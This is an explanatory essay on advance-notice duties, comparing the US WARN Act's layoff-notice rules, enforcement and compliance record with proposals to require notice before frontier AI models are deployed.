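# Mandatory Advance Notice of AI Deployment

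## What an advance-notice duty is and how the US layoff-notice law works

An advance-notice duty is a legal obligation to tell specified recipients about a planned action a set time before taking it. Since 1989, the United States has required large employers to announce plant closings and mass layoffs 60 days ahead. Researchers have proposed similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that would require companies to announce powerful systems before putting them into use. During the notice period, a regulator might test the system or alert hospitals and power companies. Software makers might repair flaws that the system would make easy to exploit, and workers might start looking for other jobs. These activities need different amounts of time and different information, so what each group could do depends a good deal on how the law defines the duty.

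### Notice, approval, disclosure and incident reporting

Under a bare notice duty, a company may go ahead with its plan once the lead time has run out, even if the recipient objects. The lead time is the number of days between when the recipient learns of the action and when it takes effect. An approval regime, by contrast, makes the action unlawful until an authority permits it. Some notice laws add a waiting period, during which the company may not act while an authority reviews the plan, but the authority still needs a separate legal power to block the plan permanently.

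*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes notice from approval. It treats reporting as a way for regulators to see what AI developers are doing, and licensing as one of the stronger ways to make developers meet safety standards. A notice duty can grow into an approval regime. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a path in which companies would first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps need permission, as they do for rocket launches.

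The US government has so far declined to impose such a duty. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A developer that offers two days of access, or none, breaks no rule. The order also states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

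A duty to publish a safety report does not necessarily provide advance notice. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to publish a transparency report on a new model. According to the think tank Brookings, the report summarizes the model's capabilities, intended uses and catastrophic risk assessments. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the publication requirements apply "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a developer can comply fully by publishing the report at the moment of release. SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public. These incident reports may help prevent another accident, but they give no advance warning of a model's release.

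### The five parts of a notice duty, and the WARN Act

Any notice duty has five parts:

- a trigger, the fact that brings the duty into force, such as a number of layoffs or an amount of computing power used in training;
- a recipient, or several;
- content, meaning what the notice must tell them;
- a lead time;
- a consequence of silence, meaning what happens to a company that gives no notice.

The notice duty in the U.S. *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* of 1988 applies to businesses with at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers, or with at least 100 employees, part-timers included, who together work 4,000 hours a week. The Act also counts as part-time anyone who has worked for the employer for fewer than six of the past twelve months, even at full hours.

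Two kinds of event require notice. A plant closing is the shutdown of a site, or of a distinct unit within it, that puts 50 or more people out of work within 30 days. A mass layoff is a cut without a shutdown that eliminates either at least 500 jobs, or at least 50 jobs that make up at least 33 percent of the site's workforce (the one-third rule). These counts exclude part-time workers.

Suppose that a site employs 600 people, none of them part-time. The statute's formula puts one-third of that workforce at 198. An employer that lays off 150 people owes no notice, even though 150 is three times the 50-worker minimum. If it lays off 210, it must notify all of them. It cannot avoid this duty by laying off 150 people in early March and 60 more in early May, because the law counts together smaller groups laid off within any 90-day period unless the employer shows that the cuts had separate causes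 and were not an attempt to evade the law.

If the 150 people were the site's whole customer-support department and the employer shut it down, the event would probably count as a plant closing, for which 50 lost jobs are enough. This is because the Labor Department's rules define an operating unit as a distinct product, operation or work function, according to *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989) in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. The one-third rule still excludes many workers. The GAO's *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003), a study by Congress's audit office, found that in 2001 more than 415,000 workers were in mass layoffs that fell short of the one-third threshold.

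The Act requires employers to notify the affected workers (or their union, if they have one), the state office that helps dislocated workers, and the chief elected official of the local government, usually a mayor. Workers can use the time to look for a job or enter training. The state office, as the GAO explains, can send staff to the site and describe its services before the workers leave and become harder to find. The Congressional Research Service's 2013 primer, *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*, points out that no central record of notices exists because employers are not required to notify any federal body. It adds that, despite the word "retraining" in its title, the Act does not fund training.

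Under the eCFR rules, a notice to a union must give the site, a company contact, the expected date of the first separation and the schedule for the rest, the job titles affected, and the names of the people who hold those jobs. A notice to a worker without a union must give the expected date of that worker's separation, either as a single day or as a 14-day window. The rules also forbid "rolling notice", which means sending routine warnings at intervals so that one is always in force.

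Employers must give 60 calendar days' notice, but three exceptions allow less. A "faltering company" may give shorter notice of a plant closing, though not of a mass layoff, if it was seeking capital or business that could have kept the plant open and reasonably believed that an announcement would have prevented it from getting that capital or business. An employer may also give shorter notice when it could not reasonably have foreseen the cause, such as a main client suddenly canceling a contract. The third exception covers natural disasters. The employer must prove that an exception applies, and it must still give as much notice as is practicable, with a short statement of the reason for the delay.

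An employer that fails to give notice owes each worker back pay and benefits for every day of missing notice, up to 60 days. Courts have disagreed on whether to count calendar days or working days, and the GAO estimates that the choice changes the sum by about 30 percent. A worker on $200 a day would be owed up to $12,000 if calendar days are counted and about $8,600 if working days are. For the 210 workers in the example, the total back pay would be roughly $2.5 million or $1.8 million. An employer that fails to notify the local government also faces a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, unless it pays the workers in full within three weeks.

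Only workers, their representatives or a local government can enforce the law, by suing the employer. The Labor Department writes the rules but cannot sue. The Act says an employer "shall not order" a closing until the 60 days are over, but it bars federal courts from using it to stop a closing or layoff. It also lets employers subtract wages and voluntary payments from what they owe. An employer can therefore give workers 60 days' pay on their last day, an arrangement known as pay in lieu, and face little further liability. This compensates workers for the missing notice but gives the state office and the mayor no advance warning. Many employers give no notice at all. The GAO estimated that in 2001 employers gave notice for only 36 percent of the events that appeared to require it, including cases where the notice was late.

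### How the Act became law

Congress first considered a federal notice bill in 1973. *Modernizing the WARN Act to Protect US Workers from AI Displacement* (Frazier, 2024) traces much of the later pressure for such a law to the 1977 closure of a Youngstown Sheet and Tube steel plant in Ohio, which put more than 5,000 people out of work in a day. Voluntary notice was rare. *Why WARN?* (Ehrenberg and Jakubson, 1990) used a government survey of workers who had lost long-held jobs between 1983 and 1987. Only 20 percent had received written notice of any length, and only 7 percent had received two months or more.

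In 1988 Congress put a notice requirement into a large trade bill. President Ronald Reagan objected to the mandate but called voluntary notice "the humane thing to do". In a radio address of May 14 (Reagan Library, 1988), he argued that a struggling business that announced a likely closure would lose its creditors, suppliers and customers, and with them its last chance of survival. He also expected firms to avoid hiring past the Act's thresholds. He vetoed the bill ten days later. His message, *Veto of H.R. 3* (White House, 1988), cited an executive at the machinery maker Caterpillar who had said the company could not know business conditions 60 days ahead. It also claimed that the rule would have meant almost half a million fewer jobs between 1982 and 1986, but the figure is hard to weigh because it came from an unnamed "independent analysis".

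Ehrenberg and Jakubson report that other opponents feared workers would leave early, productivity would drop and the plant would become harder to sell. A study of 32 plant closings from the late 1950s and early 1960s had already found that advance notice rarely led to early departures or lower productivity. But those firms had chosen to give notice, and firms that expected trouble could have chosen not to.

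The Senate voted 61 to 37 to override the veto, short of the two-thirds it needed, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 100th Congress* (1988). Congress then passed the notice requirement as a separate bill, with more than two-thirds of the votes in both houses. Reagan complained of "political shenanigans" in a statement of August 2, also in the Reagan Library, but let the bill become law without his signature. His spokesman still called it "bad legislation" but conceded that the dispute had held up trade reform for too long, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Reagan, in Boost for Bush, to Allow Plant-Closing Law*. The Act took effect in February 1989. Its faltering-company exception most directly addresses the fear that creditors would pull out.

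### Frontier models and the people a notice could serve

Proposals for AI notice mostly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Each law sets its own threshold. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as those that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because nobody can reliably predict which new models will. They suggested the amount of computing power used in training as a first, rough way to identify them, but admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation.

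External deployment makes a model available to people outside the company, including selected partners. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it, for instance to write code or run experiments. But the two can overlap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed whenever a lab uses it for sensitive work such as AI research, even if customers can use it too. The paper quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development. A notice duty tied to external release would have applied only after that use had begun.

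Advance notice of an external release gives regulators information earlier than they would otherwise get it, since the release soon produces user reports, press coverage and outside research. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use produces no such signals, and regulators cannot independently find out which systems a company is running. Notice might therefore be the only information they get about internal use.

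An AI notice could serve regulators or the people the system will affect. Government testers can help improve a system's safeguards if they get access as well as notice. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI let a British government team and one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) probe unreleased versions of their safety filters. The teams found ways around the filters, and the companies strengthened the filters in response.

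The affected people have less in common with one another. Users who have built a product on one model may want to test its successor before they depend on it. Workers may want to know if their employer plans to automate their tasks, and Frazier would amend the WARN Act to require such disclosure in some industries. The employer adopting the system would have to give that notice, since the developer does not know whose jobs are at stake.

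Security defenders, the people who maintain and protect software, offer the most concrete case. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their systems before similar models spread. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, reports that Anthropic and these partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Repair was much slower. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and of the 530 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers of open-source software, 75 had been patched. Anthropic expected many more patches, since the customary 90 days for repairs had barely begun, but some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. A few days' notice would help them little. The partners also had the model itself, whereas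 a letter announcing that such a model would appear in 60 days would let a maintainer line up staff but would not identify any flaws.

### Where the comparison with layoffs is loose

An employer planning a layoff chooses the date and the workers, so it can put both in the notice. An AI developer can't as easily identify who will lose their jobs or when. It makes a model available through a chatbot, a programming interface or a free download, and other companies build it into products that the developer may never hear of. If a translation agency lets people go a year after a release because a client has bought one of those products, the developer could not have named those workers in a notice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists uncertainty about such downstream effects, along with the variety of possible release strategies, among the reasons why deployment decisions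 are hard.

Even the date of deployment can be unclear. A company may release a model to its own staff first, then to a few dozen partners, then to paying customers, and a law has to specify which step the notice period is measured from. Internal use may have no distinct step to measure from. Kwon and Casper note that developers can retrain and reconnect internal systems continuously, without the numbered versions that customers expect. They criticize the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill, for treating deployment as a single event.

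The trigger raises a further difficulty. Employers know how many people they are dismissing, but a developer learns that a model is dangerous only if it checks. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a proposal on military AI, runs into this problem with a duty that depends on a state's own finding about its system, because an executive can avoid the duty by never making the finding. It proposes attaching the duty to the authorization of a deployment, which somebody has to give anyway. The same approach would suit a company.

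Back pay would not work as a penalty in an AI law either. It works for layoffs because each worker's wage sets the amount owed for each day of missing notice. A model's users have no such wage, and neither do the maintainers who had to patch their software in a hurry, so an AI law would need another way to measure the harm from missing notice.

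## Why firms keep plans private and when a notice rule changes that

A penalty for failing to give notice matters because companies often gain by saying nothing. The freight carrier Yellow laid off 22,000 union workers at noon on July 30, 2023, and sent out the notices that afternoon and the next morning. According to *In re Yellow Corporation* (Hall, 2026), a federal court ruling on the layoffs, Yellow had spent the previous months seeking new capital, which an early announcement could have scared away. Bad news can also drive away customers. When the Teamsters union published a strike notice on July 17, Yellow's core customers moved their shipments to other carriers within 24 hours. Workers who hear of a layoff may also slow down or leave early. The employer bears all these losses, while most of the benefit of an early warning goes to the workers.

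### A model with two parties

*Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) treats mandatory notice as a remedy for this imbalance. Its model applies to any two parties, such as a company and an investor, who at first gain y₁ and y₂ from their relationship and would get zero by leaving it. With probability θ, conditions change, and the company's payoff falls to y₁′, which is still positive, while the investor's falls to y₂′, which is negative. Only the company sees the change, and it keeps quiet because it still gains. The investor stays because the relationship is worth having on average.

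Suppose a company and an investor each normally gain 10, but there is a one-in-five chance of a change that leaves the company gaining 3 and the investor losing 8. The investor's expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 6.4, so it stays. If the change comes, the two together lose 5, so they would do better to part. The investor would leave at once if it knew about the change.

A mandate gives the investor a right to the information. The company must either share it or afterward pay compensation S equal to the investor's loss, −y₂′. If it withheld the information, it would gain 3 but owe 8, a net loss of 5. If it shares the information, the investor leaves and both get zero. The company therefore gives notice, and the joint result improves from −5 to 0.

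If the sizes are reversed, so that the company gains 8 from the change and the investor loses 3, together they are still 5 ahead, but an informed investor would leave and eliminate that surplus. Under the mandate, the company stays silent, pays the investor 3 and keeps 5. The investor ends up with zero, the same as if it had left. This outcome is also economically efficient, meaning that the total is as large as possible. A rule that required notice and allowed no payment would have eliminated the surplus of 5.

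In general, the company shares the information when y₁′ − S is below zero. Since S equals −y₂′, this means y₁′ + y₂′ is below zero, which is when parting is better for the two together.

### Notice, severance or delay

The layoff version works the same way. An employer learns that a worker's output will drop next period and can warn the worker now. A warned worker looks for another job and puts less effort into the current one, so the employer loses αy, a share α of normal output y. The worker gains σ, the value of searching while still employed. Without a mandate, no employer in the model gives notice. With one, an employer gives notice if σ exceeds αy and otherwise pays severance worth σ.

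Suppose output is worth 100 and an early start on job search is worth 15 to the worker. If notice would cut output by 10, the employer gives notice. If notice would cut output by 30, the employer pays the worker 15 in severance instead. But the employer can also postpone the layoff. If the wage is fixed at 100 and output will fall only to 95, keeping the worker costs 5, which is less than either notice or severance would cost. Cederlöf and colleagues identify this delay as the policy's only source of waste, because they assume the worker would be better off moving on.

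*Online Appendix for "Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search and Efficiency"* (2024) shows that if output declines steadily, a notice period of n days postpones the layoff by αn days. With an α of one-third, roughly the paper's estimate for Sweden, a 60-day requirement delays the layoff by 20 days, so the firm announces it 40 days before it would otherwise have happened.

The case for a mandate assumes that private contracts leave out notice even when it would be worth having, perhaps because workers overrate their job security. *Nondisclosure as a Contract Remedy* presents a rival model in which the mix of contracts with and without notice depends partly on workers being unable to sign away their right to quit. In that model, contracts do not provide too little notice, and a mandate cannot raise the joint value of the relationship and in some cases harms everyone. The two models therefore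 give different explanations for why notice is rare. The Swedish evidence favors Cederlöf and colleagues, because a longer mandate there led to longer actual notice as well as larger severance. By their reasoning, employers would have bought out the extra notice if it had cost them more than it was worth to workers. That inference depends on how easily the two sides can negotiate severance, since an employer that finds this awkward might give notice even where it is wasteful.

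### Why an AI developer could not simply pay

In the model, the option to pay instead of giving notice keeps a mandate from doing damage. Cederlöf and colleagues note that employers and workers in Sweden and the United States may legally agree to replace notice with severance. But the U.S. Department of Labor warns in its *WARN booklet for Employers* (2019) that failing to give notice undermines the other services the WARN Act was meant to support.

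A two-party model does not cover those services, and paying the workers does not make up for the warning that the state office and the mayor do not get.

Some relationships in AI resemble the model. A developer that plans to change an AI model that a business customer depends on can warn the customer or offer a refund. The developer knows who the customer is, and the two can estimate the lost sales, so paying might well be better than giving notice.

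A regulator, by contrast, wants notice for the sake of other people. If the developer releases the system unannounced and pays the regulator instead, the hospitals that the regulator might have alerted still get no warning. To replace notice, a payment would have to cover all the harm that the regulator could have prevented and reach the people who suffered it.

A developer also could not negotiate compensation with millions of strangers. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies decisions that need everyone's consent when each person's gain or loss is private knowledge. It proves that, under mild conditions, the probability of an efficient agreement to go ahead falls to zero as the number of people grows. Each person has a reason to exaggerate their loss, and nobody can check it. A law could set the compensation instead, but there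 would be no daily wage to base it on.

Compensation through the courts also has limits. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* names four factors in the choice between liability and advance regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers usually know their systems better than regulators do, which favors liability. Two other factors favor advance regulation, because the worst harms could exceed a company's assets and victims of a widely used system may be unable to trace their losses to it.

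The model also assumes that an informed party can walk away and receive a payoff of zero. A worker can look for another job, but a hospital can't avoid attackers who have a better tool for finding software flaws. Notice would only let it reduce the damage. The effects of delay differ too. Postponing a layoff keeps a worker in an unproductive job, whereas postponing the release of a dangerous system may give others time to prepare. Delay also keeps useful systems from the public for longer, so whether it helps or harms overall depends on the system.

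### When silence pays

In the examples so far, a party that stayed silent always had to pay. Real enforcement is less certain. Let p be the probability that a silent firm ends up paying, F the penalty, and c the cost to the firm of giving notice. Silence then costs pF on average. A firm that cares only about money, and treats a risk as equal to its average cost, gives notice when

pF > c.

The company in the earlier example gains 3 by staying silent, while its investor loses 8. If it has only a one-in-four chance of having to pay the 8, silence costs it 2 on average and leaves it 1 ahead, so it stays silent even though it and the investor together lose 5. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, give the standard correction, which goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. If the harm is h and the probability of having to pay is p, the fine should be h/p. Here that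 is 8 divided by one-quarter, or 32, which brings the average cost of silence back to 8.

The WARN Act makes no such correction. Most federal appeals courts count only working days when calculating back pay, so it equals the wages for the notice period. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit counts calendar days, which makes back pay about 40 percent higher.

For the 210 workers in the earlier layoff example, wages for the 60 days come to about $1.8 million. How much of that is a cost depends on whether there is still work to do. An employer that needs the workers for another two months anyway loses only some productivity. An employer whose orders have dried up pays the whole sum for nothing. Leaving out benefits and legal fees, the condition gives the lowest probability of paying at which notice breaks even:

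| Cost of giving notice | Back pay by working days | Back pay by calendar days |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of wages ($180,000) | 10% | 7% |
| One-third of wages ($600,000) | 33% | 24% |
| All wages ($1.8 million) | 100% | 71% |

Where courts count working days, an employer with idle workers thus gains nothing from giving notice, even if it is certain to be sued and lose. A firm that cares only about money also has little reason to offer pay in lieu of notice, because that means paying the full penalty, while staying silent and paying nothing has an expected cost of only p times the penalty.

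Notice seems to cost many employers little. In *Dislocated Workers*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of the GAO, Morra (1993) described a survey of employers that had given notice. Of the 251 that replied, 61 percent put the associated costs below $500. But 29 percent reported that productivity fell, and some of them linked the drop to low motivation, more paid leave or early departures. The survey covered only employers that had chosen to give notice, so it probably understates what notice would cost those that did not.

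Polinsky and Shavell explain that private lawsuits work well when victims know who harmed them. Laid-off workers know who dismissed them, but they may not know whether the law required notice. Morra knew of only 66 WARN lawsuits by December 1992, nearly four years after the Act took effect. Workers hesitated to pay for a lawyer, and lawyers had too little information about a layoff to judge whether a case was worth taking. Local officials feared that suing would make their town look hostile to business. The Act makes lawsuits somewhat easier, because one worker can sue on behalf of others and the court may award the winner's legal fees. Morra suggested that Congress consider putting the Labor Department in charge of enforcement, but it still has no such role.

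Even when workers do sue, they may recover much less than 60 days' pay. The bankruptcy court held that Yellow stopped being an "employer" once it made its last delivery, the night before the layoffs. If Yellow had been liable, the court would have cut the award to 14 days' pay because the company had acted in good faith. Hall doubted the reasoning about the last delivery but reached the same result through the faltering-company exception, so the union workers' federal claims failed. New Jersey's notice law has no such exception and still applied. Congress wrote the federal exception for companies in Yellow's position, so the ruling is hardly a failure of enforcement, but an employer deciding whether to stay silent would still consider the chance of such a ruling.

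Mistakes by courts further weaken the incentive to comply. Polinsky and Shavell show that wrongly clearing violators and wrongly punishing firms that complied weaken it equally. The first lowers the expected penalty for staying silent, and the second reduces the benefit of complying. If each kind of mistake happens a tenth of the time, the penalty's deterrent effect falls by a fifth, and the 10 percent in the table rises to 12.5 percent.

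An AI notice law could not rely much on private lawsuits, because people harmed by a system may never learn that its developer owed anyone notice. Polinsky and Shavell recommend public enforcement when victims cannot easily identify who harmed them. A regulator can see that a developer has released a model to the public and check whether it gave notice. If the developer uses the model only internally, the regulator would be unlikely to detect a violation unless it could inspect the company.

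The law could fine a company for failing to give notice, whether or not harm follows. Polinsky and Shavell note that such a fine can be smaller than one imposed after an accident, which helps when a company could not pay for the accident. If a missing notice adds a 1 percent chance of $10 billion in damage, the fine would be $100 million before any correction for p. But someone has to estimate that 1 percent, and Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that expected harm can be hard to calculate.

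### Reputation and legal caution

Firms also give notice for reasons that the formula leaves out. A mass layoff soon becomes public whether or not anyone sues, and a company that gave no warning may find it harder to hire or to keep the town's goodwill. Reputation is a weak incentive, though, for a company about to close for good. The Labor Department tells employers in its booklet that notice shows goodwill and improves their image, and that, in the experience of state staff who help laid-off workers, it tends to make sabotage less likely. The department was trying to persuade employers, and its evidence is mostly anecdotal.

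Uncertainty about the law can make a firm more careful. Polinsky and Shavell cite work by Craswell and Calfee showing that people often take excessive precautions when a court might wrongly find them at fault. The booklet describes a plant with 53 workers, five of whom have an offer of early retirement. If all five accept, only 48 workers lose their jobs and the employer owes no notice. If two refuse, 50 lose their jobs and the employer may owe all of them back pay. The department recommends giving notice in such cases.

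Excessive caution burdens recipients with unnecessary notices. The booklet tells employers not to send blanket notices when they cannot identify which workers will lose their jobs. If a rule is vague about what triggers a notice, unsure AI developers might similarly report every minor update, and a regulator would have to pick out the few notices that matter.

### When lead time is worth having

A firm can comply fully and still help nobody. Lead time has value only if:

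- the recipient has some useful action available;
- the action takes less time than the notice gives;
- the action reduces harm by more than the notice costs.

The investor in the model can leave at once, so the only open question is how the harm compares with the cost. Other recipients need time to act. A worker may find a job on the tenth day of searching or the fiftieth, so even short notice helps somewhat. A state office has to plan its visit and get staff to the site, so a warning that arrives too late for that is of little use. Of the 397 WARN notices in a sample Morra described, 20 reached the state office after the closing or layoff. According to the booklet, a worker's 60 days start when the notice arrives, not when the employer mails it.

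If a notice letter identifies no flaws, software maintainers have nothing to patch, however early it arrives. A regulator with no access to the model and no staff who can test it is in much the same position. A longer notice period would not help either of them, but access to the model might.

Giving notice creates expenses for the developer and work for the recipients, and it can delay the public's access to a useful system. A firm deciding whether to comply counts only its own costs, c. If those are the only costs that matter, a fine of h/p leads it to the right decision, where h is the harm that timely notice would have prevented and p is the chance that a silent firm is fined. The expected fine for silence is then h, so the firm gives notice whenever h exceeds c. If no recipient could have acted on the notice, h is zero and the formula gives no reason for a fine.

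## How often employers give the layoff notice the law requires

In 2001, American employers gave the full 60 days' notice for only about a quarter of the layoffs and plant closings that the WARN Act appeared to cover. The estimate comes from the GAO's 2003 audit, the most thorough attempt to measure compliance. Employers that give no notice usually leave no record that it was required, so auditors need another source to identify layoffs.

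### The audits of 1990 and 2001

The GAO got its list from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which tracked mass layoffs through claims for unemployment benefits. When at least 50 people from one establishment filed claims within five weeks, state staff called the employer to ask how many had lost their jobs, why, and whether the site was closing. BLS kept the layoffs that lasted more than 30 days, which came to 8,350 for 2001.

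BLS then removed the events that the Act did not seem to cover. It dropped 3,210 layoffs under the one-third rule, 1,264 events that involved seasonal work, and 1,120 more mainly because it had no figure for the size of the workforce. This left 1,974 events affecting about 661,000 workers. The GAO collected the WARN notices that state offices had received, and BLS searched them for each of these events by employer name and state.

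| | Mass layoffs | Plant closings | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in 2001 | 7,097 | 1,253 | 8,350 |
| Events that appeared covered | 948 (13%) | 1,026 (82%) | 1,974 (24%) |
| Share of covered events with a notice | 26% | 46% | 36% |

The 36 percent, or 717 events, includes late notices. The GAO read a random sample of 555 notices and estimated that 68 percent were dated at least 60 days before the layoff, and that the average notice was 49 days. If the same share of the 717 were on time, employers gave on-time notice in about 490 of the 1,974 events, or 25 percent. This figure is approximate because the sample came from all the notices in state files, including many for layoffs that the Act did not cover. Employers that owed notice may have given it earlier or later than those that volunteered it.

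The match could be wrong in both directions. A company that filed under its parent's name would look as if it had filed nothing, while one that announced one closing but gave no notice of another in the same state could look fully compliant. BLS had promised employers confidentiality, so the GAO could not call them to check whether they owed notice. The GAO also looked only for the state's copy of each notice, so it would have missed a letter that reached the workers but not the state. These errors make the 36 percent figure uncertain, but they would have to be very large, and mostly in one direction, for most employers to have obeyed the law.

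Many employers also gave notice when the law didn't require it. The states held 5,349 notices for 2001, far more than the number of covered events. Both the Act and its regulations encourage notice in doubtful cases, and some state officials told the GAO that they help workers in those cases too. Doubt is common, and in the 36 states that could give an estimate, offices received thousands of questions a year about the Act, many from employers asking whether it applied to them.

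An earlier GAO audit, which Morra presented to the Senate in 1993, examined layoffs from 1990 in 11 states. It excluded seasonal layoffs and those at small or unknown employers, which left 650 layoffs of 50 or more people. The Act exempted 64 percent of these, mostly through the one-third rule. Under that rule, one manufacturer owed no notice when it laid off 475 of its 1,700 workers, or 28 percent.

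This time the GAO looked only for notices of closings. Of the 149 closings it found that appeared covered, 46 percent had a notice on file with the state, the same share as in 2001. In a separate national sample of 397 notices, 29 percent gave workers less than 60 days, and 54 percent reached state offices with less than 60 days left. If an AI law required notice to several recipients, a regulator could likewise learn of a release later than the developer's customers do.

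### Whether the law raised notice at all

A law with low compliance may still have led more employers to give notice. Addison and Blackburn (1994), in *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act: Effects on Notice Provision*, tested for such an effect with the Displaced Worker Survey, in which the government asks people who have lost jobs whether they received written notice and how far in advance. They compared 1983 to 1988, when notice was voluntary, with the first three years of the mandate, and concluded that the Act had "at most a small impact" on notice of the required length, partly because its thresholds left out so many firms and layoffs.

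Addison and Blackburn described their period correctly, but their data stopped in 1991, just before advance written notice became more common. Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski (2024), in the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act*, followed the same survey to 2022, with a sample of about 45,000 displaced workers. The share with at least 30 days' written notice rose from about 9 percent in 1990–91 to about 20 percent in 1992–93, and stayed near that level for the next three decades.

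The Act came into force in February 1989, but its main effect came three years later. Fallick and colleagues have no definitive explanation for the delay but suggest two causes. Many employers did not know what the Act required: a third of those in a GAO survey were unaware of its provisions or unclear about them. Employers also could not tell whether anyone would enforce it. Workers filed few lawsuits in the first couple of years, and the number began to rise in 1991. Employers may have put the probability of paying, p in the earlier formula, close to zero until they saw others taken to court.

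The Act is the most likely explanation for the rise. The rate rose at about the same time in every region of the country, as one would expect from a federal law, and then stayed up for 30 years, which a passing cause such as the 1990–91 recession would not explain. But any other nationwide change in those years would have produced the same regional pattern, and no state was outside the Act to serve as a comparison.

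The survey figures suggest that notice doubled after 1991, which is still hard to reconcile with the audits, where the share of closings with a notice was 46 percent in both 1990 and 2001. Most of the increase may have come from layoffs, which the first audit did not compare with notices, or from employers that gave notice when the law did not require it. The 11 states in the first audit may also have differed from the rest of the country.

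The 20 percent is not a compliance rate, because the survey includes people who worked for small firms that never owed notice and counts anyone who had 30 days' notice, half of what the Act requires. It also relies on people's memories of jobs they lost up to two years earlier.

Fallick and colleagues found no discernible effect from state laws that covered more layoffs than the federal Act, but Malik and Rabier (2025), in *A Word of WARN-ing*, estimate that such laws raised the chance of lengthy notice by about 4 percentage points. The result was clearer in New York, which extended the required period from 60 to 90 days in 2009. The median notice filed in the state rose from close to 60 days to close to 90 and has stayed there. In Illinois, where state law kept the 60-day period, the median did not rise in this way.

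Employers that file notices therefore seem to adjust to whatever notice period the law sets. The New York figures cover only those employers, so they do not show whether the longer period led others to stop filing. A longer notice period in an AI law might bring earlier notice from developers that would comply anyway, without changing what the rest do.

### Staying below the thresholds

Some employers legally give no notice because they have arranged the layoff so that the Act does not apply. Lawyers told the GAO that some employers adjust their numbers to fit the one-third rule or spread job cuts over time. Because the Act adds up separate cuts only within a 90-day period, a company with 150 workers can lay off 20 people on each of days 1, 46 and 92 without owing notice. No 90-day period contains more than 40 of the 60 job losses, which is below the minimum of 50.

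Neither audit can show how often employers avoid the notice requirement by keeping layoffs just below its thresholds. A layoff of 49 people would not appear in the BLS statistics at all, and a layoff of just under a third of the workforce would appear as an exempt event. The compliance rate therefore leaves out these employers.

Employers and workers also argue in court about whom to count and where. In cases the GAO reviewed, one court left out employees who had quit voluntarily, so the layoff fell short of 50 people. Another refused to treat a mortgage company's separate offices in Philadelphia as a single site. In January 2014, a casino in Queens, New York, closed its buffet restaurant and gave 177 workers letters dated the day it closed. A trial court dismissed their lawsuit because it did not consider the buffet a distinct operating unit. *Court Rules Restaurant Employees May Have Been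 Entitled to WARN Act Notice* (Deschenaux, 2023) reports that an appeals court revived the case nine years after the closing, but decided only that the workers could continue their lawsuit.

### Buying out the notice

Employer and worker representatives told the GAO that some companies offer workers money in place of notice, or ask them to sign away their rights under the Act, sometimes in return for severance pay. Courts have enforced these waivers. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that a release of legal claims could bar a WARN lawsuit even though the release didn't mention WARN.

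An employer normally has to give workers something they aren't already owed in exchange for a waiver. A trial court threw out the waivers that workers at the cable maker Okonite had signed, because their union contract already entitled them to the severance they received for signing. An appeals court found the contract ambiguous and sent the case back.

The GAO could not tell how many of the employers without a notice had paid workers instead of notifying them. This affects how to judge the 36 percent figure, because a worker who received two months' pay is much better off than one who received nothing, even though the state office gets no warning in either case.

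Employers may make some of these payments because they fear what workers will do with the information. The GAO interviewed 23 employers that had given notice. Seventeen said that some workers had resigned early, but only two called this a hardship. Two reported sabotage. The group was small, and employers that had closed entirely were hard to reach.

### Same-day notice

The Act's exceptions can reduce the required notice to nothing, and one issue in the Yellow case was how fully an employer must explain why it gave short notice. The bankruptcy court held that Yellow's letters contained too few facts to justify the short notice. Hall disagreed. Yellow had written that it had hoped to raise money and win business to prevent the closings and had failed, and Hall found this sufficient for the faltering-company exception.

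Spirit Airlines relied on similar reasoning when it stopped flying in May 2026. It told employees that an earlier announcement would have harmed its search for capital, which included a request for a $500 million government rescue. It also blamed a sudden rise in fuel prices caused by war in the Middle East. Former employees dispute this in a lawsuit on behalf of about 17,000 people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Spirit Layoff Suit Puts Spotlight on Labor Rights in Bankruptcy* (2026). They say the company kept issuing misleadingly positive statements until its final hours. Spirit's lawyer called the situation "the textbook case for the faltering company exception".

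Jack Raisner, a lawyer whose firm handles WARN cases, told Bloomberg Government that a company in this position can send a conditional notice, warning workers that their jobs will end unless it solves a particular problem. Such a notice would have given Spirit's staff some time. It would also have been public, and customers can react quickly, as they did to the strike notice at Yellow.

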